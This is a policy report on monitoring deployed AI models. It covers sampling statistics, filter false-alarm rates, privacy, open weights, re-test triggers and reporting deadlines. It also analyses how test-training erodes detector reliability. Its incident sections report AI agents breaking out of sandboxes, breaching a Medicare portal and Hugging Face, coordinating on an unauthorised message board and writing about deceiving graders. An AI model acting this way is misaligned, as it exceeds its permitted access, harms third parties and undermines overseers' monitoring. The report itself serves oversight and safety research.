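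Suppose an employer screens job candidates with an application that runs on a rented model. The company hosting the model knows how many requests the application sends. The model's developer knows which version answered them and how it performed in tests. The application provider knows that the requests contain CVs and what instructions go with them. The employer knows who got an interview, while a rejected candidate may not know that AI was involved. To find out whether the tool discriminates, someone has to connect the employer's results with the application's instructions and the model version. Stein and colleagues call this "interconnected" monitoring and argue that governments have to organise it, because companies have little incentive to share the information.

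The table shows what each party can usually see and what a mandate would have to make it share.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | What a mandate should make it share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Which customers run which models, volume of use, downtime | What the application is for and what happens as a result | Totals by industry and region; signs of serious misuse |
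| Developer | Model versions, test results, changes to filters, conversations in its own products | Results in the outside world; use on other companies' servers | Changes to models and filters; rates of misuse, with sample sizes; incidents |
| Application provider | Purpose, instructions, connected tools, users' complaints | The model's weights and training data; the same fault in other companies' products | Intended uses and connected tools; incidents, to both developer and regulator |
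| Business user | Decisions made with the system and their results | Why the model gave an answer; which version gave it | Incidents, and results in high-stakes uses such as hiring |
| Individual user or affected person | The harm itself | The model's version, and sometimes whether AI was involved | Nothing compulsory, but a simple way to complain |

When a developer uses its own model internally, it is also the host, the application provider and the business user. It therefore holds nearly all the evidence, and a regulator can request that evidence from one company.

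Stein and colleagues also list drawbacks to sharing. Figures on use by industry could show competitors gaps in the market. Figures on refused requests and closed accounts could help attackers, and reporting them gives developers a reason to detect less misuse, because they would then have fewer cases to report. A regulator can weaken that incentive by requiring developers to report how well their detection works alongside the number of cases. Voluntary requests are more flexible than legal ones, but the companies that respond may not be typical. Britain's statistics office already receives combined figures from payment companies, which is a precedent for a regular feed of data without individual records.

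### How many conversations to review

Counts of detected violations are hard to interpret. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a social network that starts removing more hate speech. Users may have posted more of it, or the network may have looked harder or changed its rules. User reports don't reliably show how common violations are either, because many harms go unreported, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) points out.

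Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) says that the company's own systems, not users, found over 97% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook, up from 23.6% when it began reporting this figure. But the figure leaves out hate speech that nobody found. Meta therefore also uses samples to estimate prevalence, which is how often people see content that breaks the rules. AI developers could do the same by reviewing a random sample of conversations, whether or not a filter has flagged them.

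The most serious events are rare, so even a large sample may contain none. A sample with no events still gives an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no events in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a sample of that size would contain at least one event more than 95% of the time.

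To show that an event happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a developer would therefore have to review about 300,000 conversations and find no cases. Showing that it happens in fewer than 1 in a million would take about 3 million. If reviewers find one case, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need a sample more than 50% larger to support the same claim.

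A sample of 300,000 conversations with no events cannot rule out a rate just below 1 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million conversations, that rate would mean almost 1,000 events. That many might be tolerable for leaked passwords, but not for practical help with a biological weapon.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the developer needs 600,000 conversations for the same bound. It assumes too that the conversations are independent, which they are not if a few heavy users supply many of them. As an extreme example, if 30,000 users supply ten conversations each and each repeat the same behaviour all ten times, the 300,000 conversations carry only as much information as 30,000, and the bound weakens to 1 in 10,000. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of separate users as well as the number of conversations.

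Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. AI reviewers are far cheaper. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise how people use Claude, and reports that running it on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, 300,000 conversations would cost less than $150. But summarising a conversation is easier than judging whether it contains a subtle attack. People would also still have to check a sample of the AI reviewer's verdicts to find out how often it is wrong.

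Developers can also get more from each review by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for this in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content* combines such machine-assisted sampling with labels from a language model. Suppose a filter marks 1 million of 100 million conversations as suspicious. If reviewers read a random 30,000 of these and find nothing, the upper bound for the suspicious group is 1 in 10,000, or 100 events in total. Those events would make up at most 1 per million of all conversations on the service, a bound that would have taken 3 million reviews with simple random sampling. However, this bound does not cover events among the 99 million conversations that the filter passed. For those, the developer would still have to review 300,000 to reach a bound of 1 in 100,000.

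Social networks already report upper limits for rare violations. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company often finds too few of the rarest violations to estimate their frequency precisely, so it can give an upper limit instead. An AI mandate could require the same, along with the sample size and the share of real cases that reviewers catch. Otherwise, a developer could review 1,000 conversations and truthfully report that it found no serious misuse. The upper limit would be 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 possible cases on a service with 100 million conversations.

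### Why most alarms are false

Sampling can estimate how common an event is, but it will miss most individual cases. To catch those, a developer has to run an automatic filter on all conversations. When the events are rare, even a good filter produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

If one in a million conversations involves a serious attempt at misuse, 100 million conversations would include 100 real cases. A filter that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations would catch 90 real cases and miss 10. It would also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

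The same filter would do much better against a more common problem. If 1 in 1,000 conversations broke the rules, it would flag 90,000 real cases and roughly 100,000 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) calls this share "precision", and the company estimates it by checking samples of the content it has acted on. Because precision depends on how common the problem is, a regulator can learn almost nothing about a filter's precision on bioweapons from its precision on spam.

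A developer that suspended every user with a flagged conversation would punish about a thousand innocent people for each real offender, if each conversation came from a different person. The usual remedy is a second stage of review. A slower and more capable AI model rereads the flagged conversations, and people read whatever it still considers dangerous. Suppose the AI reviewer keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false ones:

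| | Real cases | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after AI review | 81 | about 1,000 |

Staff now have to read about 1,080 conversations. At ten minutes each, that takes 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours without the AI reviewer. But the developer misses nine more real cases, for a total of 19 out of 100. It also takes longer to respond, which matters if an attack is under way, and staff still read the private conversations of about 1,000 people who did nothing wrong.

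The AI reviewer may also clear fewer false alarms than its test results suggest. The harmless conversations it reviews are ones the first filter has already flagged by mistake, and if it relies on similar clues, it will make many of the same mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters often flagged requests for help with a CV, probably because CVs are full of personal details. The filters also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A developer should test the reviewer on false alarms like these instead of on ordinary conversations.

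The detection rate is harder to check than the false-alarm rate. In the example, the filter misses 10 cases among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample will almost certainly contain none of them. A developer can plant staged cases and count how many the filter catches, but they will resemble the attacks its testers thought of. The detection rate can also vary widely between topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that the filters flagged 60% of conversations in a group about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Another AI model judged which conversations were concerning, so the comparison shows where the filters may be weak but doesn't give an exact error rate.

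Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but together they were coordinated abuse. Even a perfectly accurate filter would have missed this if it judged conversations one at a time.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal problems, and employees paste in confidential documents. Monitoring means that a person or another program examines this material. Most of it is innocent, and users may stop asking for help with sensitive problems if they expect strangers to read their messages. The privacy objection is stronger when the state reads the messages. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, particularly where politics is becoming more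 authoritarian, and they compare it to the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones.

One reply is that people need to read only a random sample of conversations. A sample of 300,000 from 100 million conversations is only 0.3%, which greatly reduces the number of people affected but does not help those whose conversations are in the sample. Developers could also concentrate on businesses that run AI agents or work in high-risk industries, an option Stein and Dunlop mention. This would spare most private users, but it would miss a lone user planning an attack.

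Developers can also delete conversations after a fixed time. This limits the damage from a leak and prevents new uses of old messages, but evidence may disappear before anyone knows it matters. By the end of the six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, a developer that deleted conversations after 30 days would have lost those from the first twelve days. Anthropic has agreements with some customers to keep none of their conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic's analysis excludes those customers.

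The most developed reply is aggregate analysis, which reports patterns without showing anyone the conversations. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, works in several steps:

- An AI model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details.
- The system groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate users.
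- A model writes a short description of each remaining group.
- Another check removes any description that contains private information.

Clio assigned 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category. Tamkin and colleagues also checked the final descriptions it produced from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information.

Researchers disagree about how far this protection can be trusted. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source software project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the system on artificial medical conversations.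 It assumed an attacker who already knows a few facts about a person and can add their own conversations to the data. This attacker could recover the person's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice, because it announces the period a study covers only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to turn up in a small random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in a study, or an acquaintance, might know enough to try, and that the protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations. The two results are compatible, because the Imperial team worked from finished summaries while the attacker in the other study could influence what went into them. A regulator that relies on published summaries should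 ask for an audit that covers both kinds of attacker.

Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a formal guarantee that sets a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. At least one system for analysing chats already offers this. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

Even with perfect privacy protection, aggregates leave out much of what a safety regulator needs, including the most urgent cases. Clio discards small groups to protect individuals, so it would leave out a single user who gets help with a weapon. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its own rules, it therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results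 to individual accounts.

Aggregates can also show problems that don't exist. If researchers ask the AI model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". In its pilot with outside researchers, nobody could compare the categories with the original messages, so mistakes were hard to catch. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford team's data because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. The pilot excluded business accounts and companies that build Claude into their own products, so its findings may not hold for them.

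These limits suggest that a mandate should set different rules for different kinds of access. Automatic filters could scan all stored conversations, while a small number of trained staff could read flagged ones and a random sample, logging each time they do so. Regulators and outside researchers would normally receive only totals and summaries. Stein and colleagues likewise recommend that as few employees as possible see personal data. Users would still lose some privacy, but staff would read conversations only when totals and summaries are not enough.

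### Open weights and customers' own servers

Everything so far assumes that some company can see how people use the model. This may not be true once a developer publishes the model's weights.

How much can be monitored depends on where the model runs. Many users of open-weight models rent computers from a cloud company or use a hosting service. Stein and colleagues point out that the host still receives and processes the data, even though the developer may not. A monitoring mandate should therefore cover large hosts as well as developers. A hosting service that answers requests directly can run filters and sample conversations much as a developer would. A company that only rents out computers may know little more than how much computing a customer uses, and its customers will expect it not to look further.

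If people run the model on their own machines, no host is involved and nobody can collect usage data on any scale. A regulator then has to work with indirect evidence:

- Hosting sites can count downloads and list modified versions that users have published, though one download may serve one person or a million.
- Testers can examine the published weights at any time, including modified versions with the safeguards removed.
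- Surveys can show which businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau already runs one.
- Volunteers can donate their conversations, although people with something to hide are unlikely to take part.
- Police, security companies and victims can report incidents, if they can tell which model was involved.

Developers can add watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or images as the output of a particular model. But Rao and colleagues cite research showing that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text.

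None of this evidence gives a rate. If investigators link five attacks to an open-weight model, they know it has caused harm, but not whether those five came from a million uses or a billion. The rule of three does not help, because it requires a random sample of conversations and nobody has collected them. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing before release, and testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

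A business that runs a closed model on its own servers is easier to monitor, because it has a contract with the developer. The contract can require it to keep logs, run the developer's filters, and report incidents and totals without handing over any conversations. A hospital could report that its staff had reviewed 30,000 conversations and found no serious errors, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of serious errors. The developer could combine such figures from many customers if they all defined serious errors the same way. The developer would still depend on each customer's honesty, so the mandate should also give the regulator a right to inspect the logs.

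## When to test again, report and intervene

A monitoring rule also has to specify when a developer must repeat its tests, how quickly it must report an incident, and when it must restrict or withdraw a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and Hugging Face's systems. In both cases, weeks passed before anyone took effective action, though for different reasons.

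### How a test result goes out of date

A model's test results can become outdated even if its weights haven't changed. Each result applies to a particular set-up, which includes the model's instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards as well as its weights.

New tools are the simplest reason to test a model again. If a customer gives a text-only model a browser and a saved password, it can log in to a website. A test of the text-only version doesn't measure how often the model would misuse the password.

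A larger computing budget lets a model work for longer or try more often. If a model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If computing becomes cheaper, a budget that looked unrealistic during the test may be ordinary a year later.

Someone may also find a better elicitation method, as the team did when it gave GPT-4 Turbo better scaffolding. Finally, customers can fine-tune a model, which changes the weights of their copy but not the developer's and may weaken its refusals.

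A model's set-up can affect how often it misbehaves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote an evaluation of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate "can drop" by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software of a commercial product, instead of the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses for research models. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model that misbehaved in 1 in 10,000 runs inside the developer's product could misbehave in 1 in 100 runs for a customer who replaced the instructions. But OpenAI reported the figure itself, without a sample size, and "can drop" suggests a favourable case, not an average.

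In some runs, OpenAI let its agents reason for much longer than its products allow. Agents with larger computing budgets were also more likely to join an unauthorised message board that agents had set up before the breach, so a test with a small budget would have made the same model look better behaved. The agents mostly used the board to discuss tasks they could not solve. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

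These changes are separate from the progress between one model and the next. A new model that scores twice as high as its predecessor needs its own tests, but its release does not make the older model more capable. A regulator who confuses the two might order unnecessary tests of an old model because a new one has come out, or assume that an old model's results still hold because its developer has not released a newer one.

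### What should trigger a new test

A re-test trigger is an event or date that obliges a developer or regulator to run evaluations again. The table lists the main candidates.

| Trigger | Who usually knows first | What to test again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The developer, or a customer who fine-tuned the model | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards | The developer may decide that a change is too small to count |
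| New tools or permissions | The developer or application provider | Whatever the tool could affect, with the tool connected | Customers can add tools without telling the developer |
| New elicitation method | Often an outside researcher or an attacker | Capabilities, then the safeguards that depend on them | The person who finds the method may keep it secret |
| Incident or near miss | The developer, a customer or the victim | The situation that went wrong, and similar ones | It comes after the event, and only if someone notices |
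| Fixed date | Everyone | A standard set of tests | It may come months after the change that mattered |

Event triggers focus effort on times when something has changed, but they depend on someone noticing the event and admitting that it counts. A rule triggered only by new weights would have missed the product changes behind the Claude Code complaints. A developer might also make ten updates, each too minor to require a test, and end up with a very different product. A regulator can prevent this by having developers compare each update with the last fully tested version instead of the previous update.

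Fixed test dates are easier to enforce, because a regulator can see that a report is late without inside information. Tests on fixed dates also catch changes that nobody noticed. But if changes happen at random times, a test every six months comes on average three months after the change, and some versions may never be tested. A regulator that tested Anthropic's Fable models only in June and December 2026 would never have examined version 5.1, which came out in September and had a successor by November.

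A mandate therefore needs both scheduled and event-triggered tests, with the schedule covering any events that are missed. The EU's code of practice already combines the two for Model Reports. Deciding how much testing each trigger should require is harder. Even light checks can take a week or more, so nobody could repeat a full assessment every time a developer rewrites an instruction. Developers could run automated tests after every change and save slower tests by expert attackers for new weights, powerful new tools and serious incidents.

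### A worked procedure from ETSI

Security teams often rely on audit documents that describe how a system worked months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a procedure for keeping this evidence current. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) calls for new assessments on a schedule and after events such as a system update, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. ETSI offers the procedure as one way to meet the AI Act's aims for high-risk systems, but the Act does not require it.

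One of ETSI's invented examples is a model that forecasts an online shop's sales for the coming week. The model learned from past sales, so its forecasts may go wrong if customers change their habits. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Trigger: the provider checks the system every day and whenever it deploys a new version.
2. Measurement: software compares recent data with the training data and calculates the "population stability index", a standard measure of how far two sets of data differ.
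3. Threshold: the provider has set a limit of 0.20 in advance. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the data are stable and one above 0.25 means a major shift.
4. Finding: in early August 2025 the index reaches 0.27, after three days in a row above the limit. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)".
5. Correction: the provider has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it processes its inputs.
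6. New measurement: the next cycle shows whether the correction worked. ETSI's example ends before this step.

To calculate the index, the software divides the data into groups. For each group it multiplies (recent share − training share) by ln(recent share ÷ training share), then adds the results. Suppose half the orders in the training data were for discounted goods, but three quarters of recent orders are. The index is 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.27, which would be enough to fail.

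The index shows that the shop's customers have changed, but not that the forecasts are wrong, so the shop should treat it as a reason to test them. The same applies to advanced AI models. If customers suddenly start using a chatbot for medical questions, the developer should test its medical answers, even if nobody has complained.

Much depends on who sets the threshold. In another of ETSI's examples, a company uses AI to summarise customer messages, and the system passes if no more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data. It passes with 0.3%, which would be 3,000 in every million. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and it requires providers to justify their limits. But a provider that chooses self-assessment sets the limits, runs the measurements and judges the results. For serious harms, a regulator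 should at least approve the limits.

The procedure is harder to apply to an advanced general-purpose model, because no single index shows whether a model will exceed its instructions. But a developer can choose a limit before it sees the result. Suppose it gives a model access to email and decides that at most 1 test run in 1,000 may end with an unauthorised message. It finds 6 in 3,000, twice the limit, so it makes the model ask for approval before sending. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is now below the limit would take about 3,000 new runs without a single failure. If the developer instead retrains the model on the failed runs, it needs new scenarios, because the model may have learned only how to handle the old ones.

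ETSI also allows a product's assessment to draw automatically on the supplier's assessment of the underlying model. A bank whose chatbot runs on a rented model could then learn that the model had failed a test without waiting for a notice from the developer.

### What to do after a bad result

A failed test or an incident does not always justify taking a model off the market. The table lists the main responses, from mildest to most severe. The last column applies when people have downloaded the weights and run the model on their own machines.

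| Response | What the developer does | Cost to users | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Reviews more activity, or has a second model check risky actions | Less privacy; slower work | Fails, because the developer sees nothing |
| Restricted access | Limits the model, or one of its abilities, to approved customers | Legitimate users without approval lose it | Fails for anyone who has the weights |
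| Disabled tools | Switches off a browser, email or the ability to run programs | People have to do the work by hand | Fails, because users connect their own tools |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the current model with its predecessor | Improvements disappear; products built for the new version may break | Fails unless users choose to switch |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | Every product that depends on it stops or needs a replacement | Stops some new downloads, but not existing copies |

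Milder responses are sometimes enough. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission and can block them or ask the user first. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. Users would face interruptions, but they could keep the model and its tools.

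An earlier version of a model can be less safe than its successor. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had gone back to 5.1 to fix an unrelated fault in 5.2, it might have fixed that fault but increased the sandbox misconduct. Developers should therefore keep at least one earlier version ready for use and know how it performs on current tests.

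Withdrawal is easiest when few people depend on a model. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, along with models derived from it, and moved their weights to restricted storage. Only a few of its own staff had used the model. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies' products depend on would do much more damage, so a developer has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. A regulator can reduce that damage by requiring developers to have a replacement ready and large customers to be able to switch to it.

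Even withdrawing an open-weight model does little once people have copied it. A developer can publish a corrected version and warn users, and a regulator can ask cloud companies to stop running the old one, but these steps don't stop someone with a private copy from using it. This is a reason to offer a model through the developer's own servers for some months before publishing its weights, while every response in the table is still available. However, independent researchers and small companies would have to wait for a model they can inspect and adapt.

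### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use the portal to look up aggregate figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

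| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
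| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, 84 days before 10 September.

Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the agent was in testing or training, but the published accounts do not make clear which. A monitoring rule limited to public use would not have covered it.

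Reporting deadlines generally run from the day a developer learns of an incident, so a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days but could have shortened the next 29. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. The EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have required a report 24 days before the email, and California's fifteen-day limit would have required one 14 days before. Even with the 72-hour rule, the government would have heard 57 days after the agent got in. The reports could have been due earlier if OpenAI's staff knew about the breach before they documented it.

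These savings also depend on a law that covers the event. California's definition would probably exclude it, since nobody was hurt, and the EU code applies only to a "serious" breach. Australian government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken any law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by the broadcaster ABC.

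Only better detection could have shortened the longest delay. OpenAI began its review after the Hugging Face breach in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so without that unrelated breach the company might not have looked. The review also depended on OpenAI still having its June records in August. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have been much less likely to find the Medicare case. ETSI gives two example retention periods for evidence, 180 and 365 days. Keeping a developer's internal agent logs that long raises fewer privacy concerns than keeping customers' conversations.

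The government also caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on the fifth day and informed the AI Safety Institute on the ninth. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. A law can fix the last problem by naming one office that receives such reports at any hour and must pass them on.

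OpenAI appears to have been late in reporting a breach of a German wiki earlier in 2026, not in detecting it. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed its agents' takeover of the site only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. If the employees are right, a legal deadline for reporting would have helped, particularly alongside protection for staff who report a breach themselves.

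### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up several warnings before the breach, which took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company's technical report gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was more than six weeks before the breach.
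- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and discovered the message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after a shared server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version into use the next day.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

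Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered, even though colleagues had seen it weeks before. Someone who sees only a burst of network traffic may reasonably treat it as a technical nuisance, but alongside the observations from May, the same traffic looks like agents repeatedly evading their limits.

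The company also had a gap in its monitoring. It already used automated monitors to read models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), but it had focused on its staff's use of programming agents and paid less attention to research runs, where the agents had fewer safeguards.

The repair in early July did not solve the problem either. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses its responders had found, but within about a day of the restart the agents found another way out. In ETSI's procedure, a correction counts as successful only after a new measurement. A small trial on an isolated copy of the system, with agents given the same kind of impossible tasks, might have shown that they would look for other ways out.

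OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

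That claim is plausible but hard to check. OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and has improved its searches for this type of behaviour with hindsight. The method also depends on models writing openly about their plans. The models in this incident wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders, but later models may not. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, assessed the models' behaviour separately, and their findings came out the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Such outside reviews are valuable because OpenAI's report quotes very little of the models' reasoning, so readers can't easily judge how obvious the warnings were.

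An earlier alert would not have been enough. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the evaluation continued. The new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitors, because staff now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue rather than a reason to stop it. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, since most alarms about rare events are false. Pausing an internal test usually means losing a few hours of work, which is minor compared with a break-in at another company. Pausing a public product after every unexplained alert would disrupt its users far more, so a mandate could reasonably set a stricter rule for internal runs than for products on sale.

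## Why training on a test changes what a pass means

If a developer trains a model on the cases it failed and runs the test again, a better score alone doesn't show that the model is safer. So the confidence a pass deserves depends on how the developer used the test beforehand.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, and 800 of them are sound, meaning they have the quality the test is meant to measure. A sound model passes the test 95% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. On average, 760 sound models and 40 unsound ones pass. Of the 800 that pass, 95% are sound, so a pass raises the developer's confidence in a model from 80% to 95%.

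Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that a model is sound by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of sound models divided by that of unsound ones. Here the odds start at 4 to 1 and the ratio is 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, so the odds after a pass are 19 to 1.

Now suppose the developer trains all the candidates on the test. The training helps, and 900 of the 1,000 models are now sound. But the other 100 have practised on the same questions and pass 90% of the time. On average, 855 sound models and 90 unsound ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 90.5% chance of being sound, compared with 90% before the test was run.

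A failure also becomes less informative. Before the training, 80% of the models that failed were unsound, but afterwards only 18% were, so a developer that discards the failures will mostly throw away sound models.

Whether the training was worthwhile depends on whether the developer releases only models that pass. If it releases every model, training cuts the share of released models that are unsound from 20% to 10%. If it releases only models that pass, training raises that share from 5% to 9.5%.

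A second test that the developer has withheld from training can restore the lost information. Suppose it has the original pass rates, 95% for sound models and 20% for unsound ones, and is independent of the first, so unsound models that passed the first are no more likely than other unsound models to pass the second. Of the 945 models that passed the first test, about 812 sound ones and 18 unsound ones also pass the second, which raises confidence that a passing model is sound to about 98%.

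But if the two tests are similar, training on the first will also help unsound models pass the second. If they pass it 60% of the time, 54 of them get through and confidence is about 94%, slightly lower than the 95% the developer would have had with one test and no training.

The developer could also train on neither test. About 722 sound models and 8 unsound ones would then pass both, so the developer could be almost 99% confident that a passing model is sound. But it would reject 270 of its 1,000 candidates instead of 170, which matters if each one takes months of computing.

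The percentages here are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a real test. To measure them, a developer would need many models that it already knew to be sound or unsound.

### Training, selecting and re-testing

A developer can also use a test without training on it, by discarding models that fail or by repeating the test on the same model. The table compares these uses, assuming in each case that 80% of models are sound to begin with.

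| What the developer does | Sound models before the test | Sound models that pass | Unsound models that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests each model once | 80% | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Trains on the test | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Discards failures and draws new candidates until one passes | 80% | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Tests one model up to five times, until it passes | 80% | nearly 100% | 67% | 86% |

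Drawing new candidates does not weaken the test, because developers make each one without using the test. An unsound candidate still has only a 20% chance of passing, no matter how many others failed before it.

If a test's result is partly random, repeating it on the same model gives an unsound model more chances to pass. An unsound model that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five independent attempts. If the developer reports only the successful attempt, a regulator will be 95% confident that the model is sound when they should be 86% confident.

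Repeated testing is informative if the developer reports every result. If the developer runs the test five times, four passes and one failure would justify about 99% confidence that the model is sound. Four failures followed by a pass would mean that the model is almost certainly unsound. A regulator should therefore require developers to set the number of attempts in advance, or at least to report every attempt.

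It should also ask how many candidates failed before one passed. The 95% in the table is based on the developer knowing that 80% of its candidates are sound. Suppose instead that either 95% or 65% of the models its training method produces are sound, and the developer considers both rates equally likely. If the first candidate passes, confidence that it is sound is still 95%. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the rate is almost certainly 65%, and confidence in the fifth model is only about 90%.

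When a model fails a test, real developers usually study the failure and change the training rather than replace the model with a random new one. If they find and fix a general cause, more of the next candidates will be sound. If they add training examples that look like the failed questions, they are training on the test by hand, even though no test item enters the data.

### Is selection just a gentler form of training?

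A misalignment detector is any method of finding models whose aims or behavior conflict with their developer's intentions. Some AI safety researchers argue that using a detector to choose among models differs in kind from training models against it. Many people assume instead that both make the detector less reliable in the same way, though choosing does so more slowly.

The argument starts from a pessimistic case. It assumes that only one in ten training methods produces a sound model, and that the detector is right 90% of the time about both sound and unsound models. It also assumes the detector is easy to fool, because a small change to the weights is enough to make a failing unsound model pass without making it sound.

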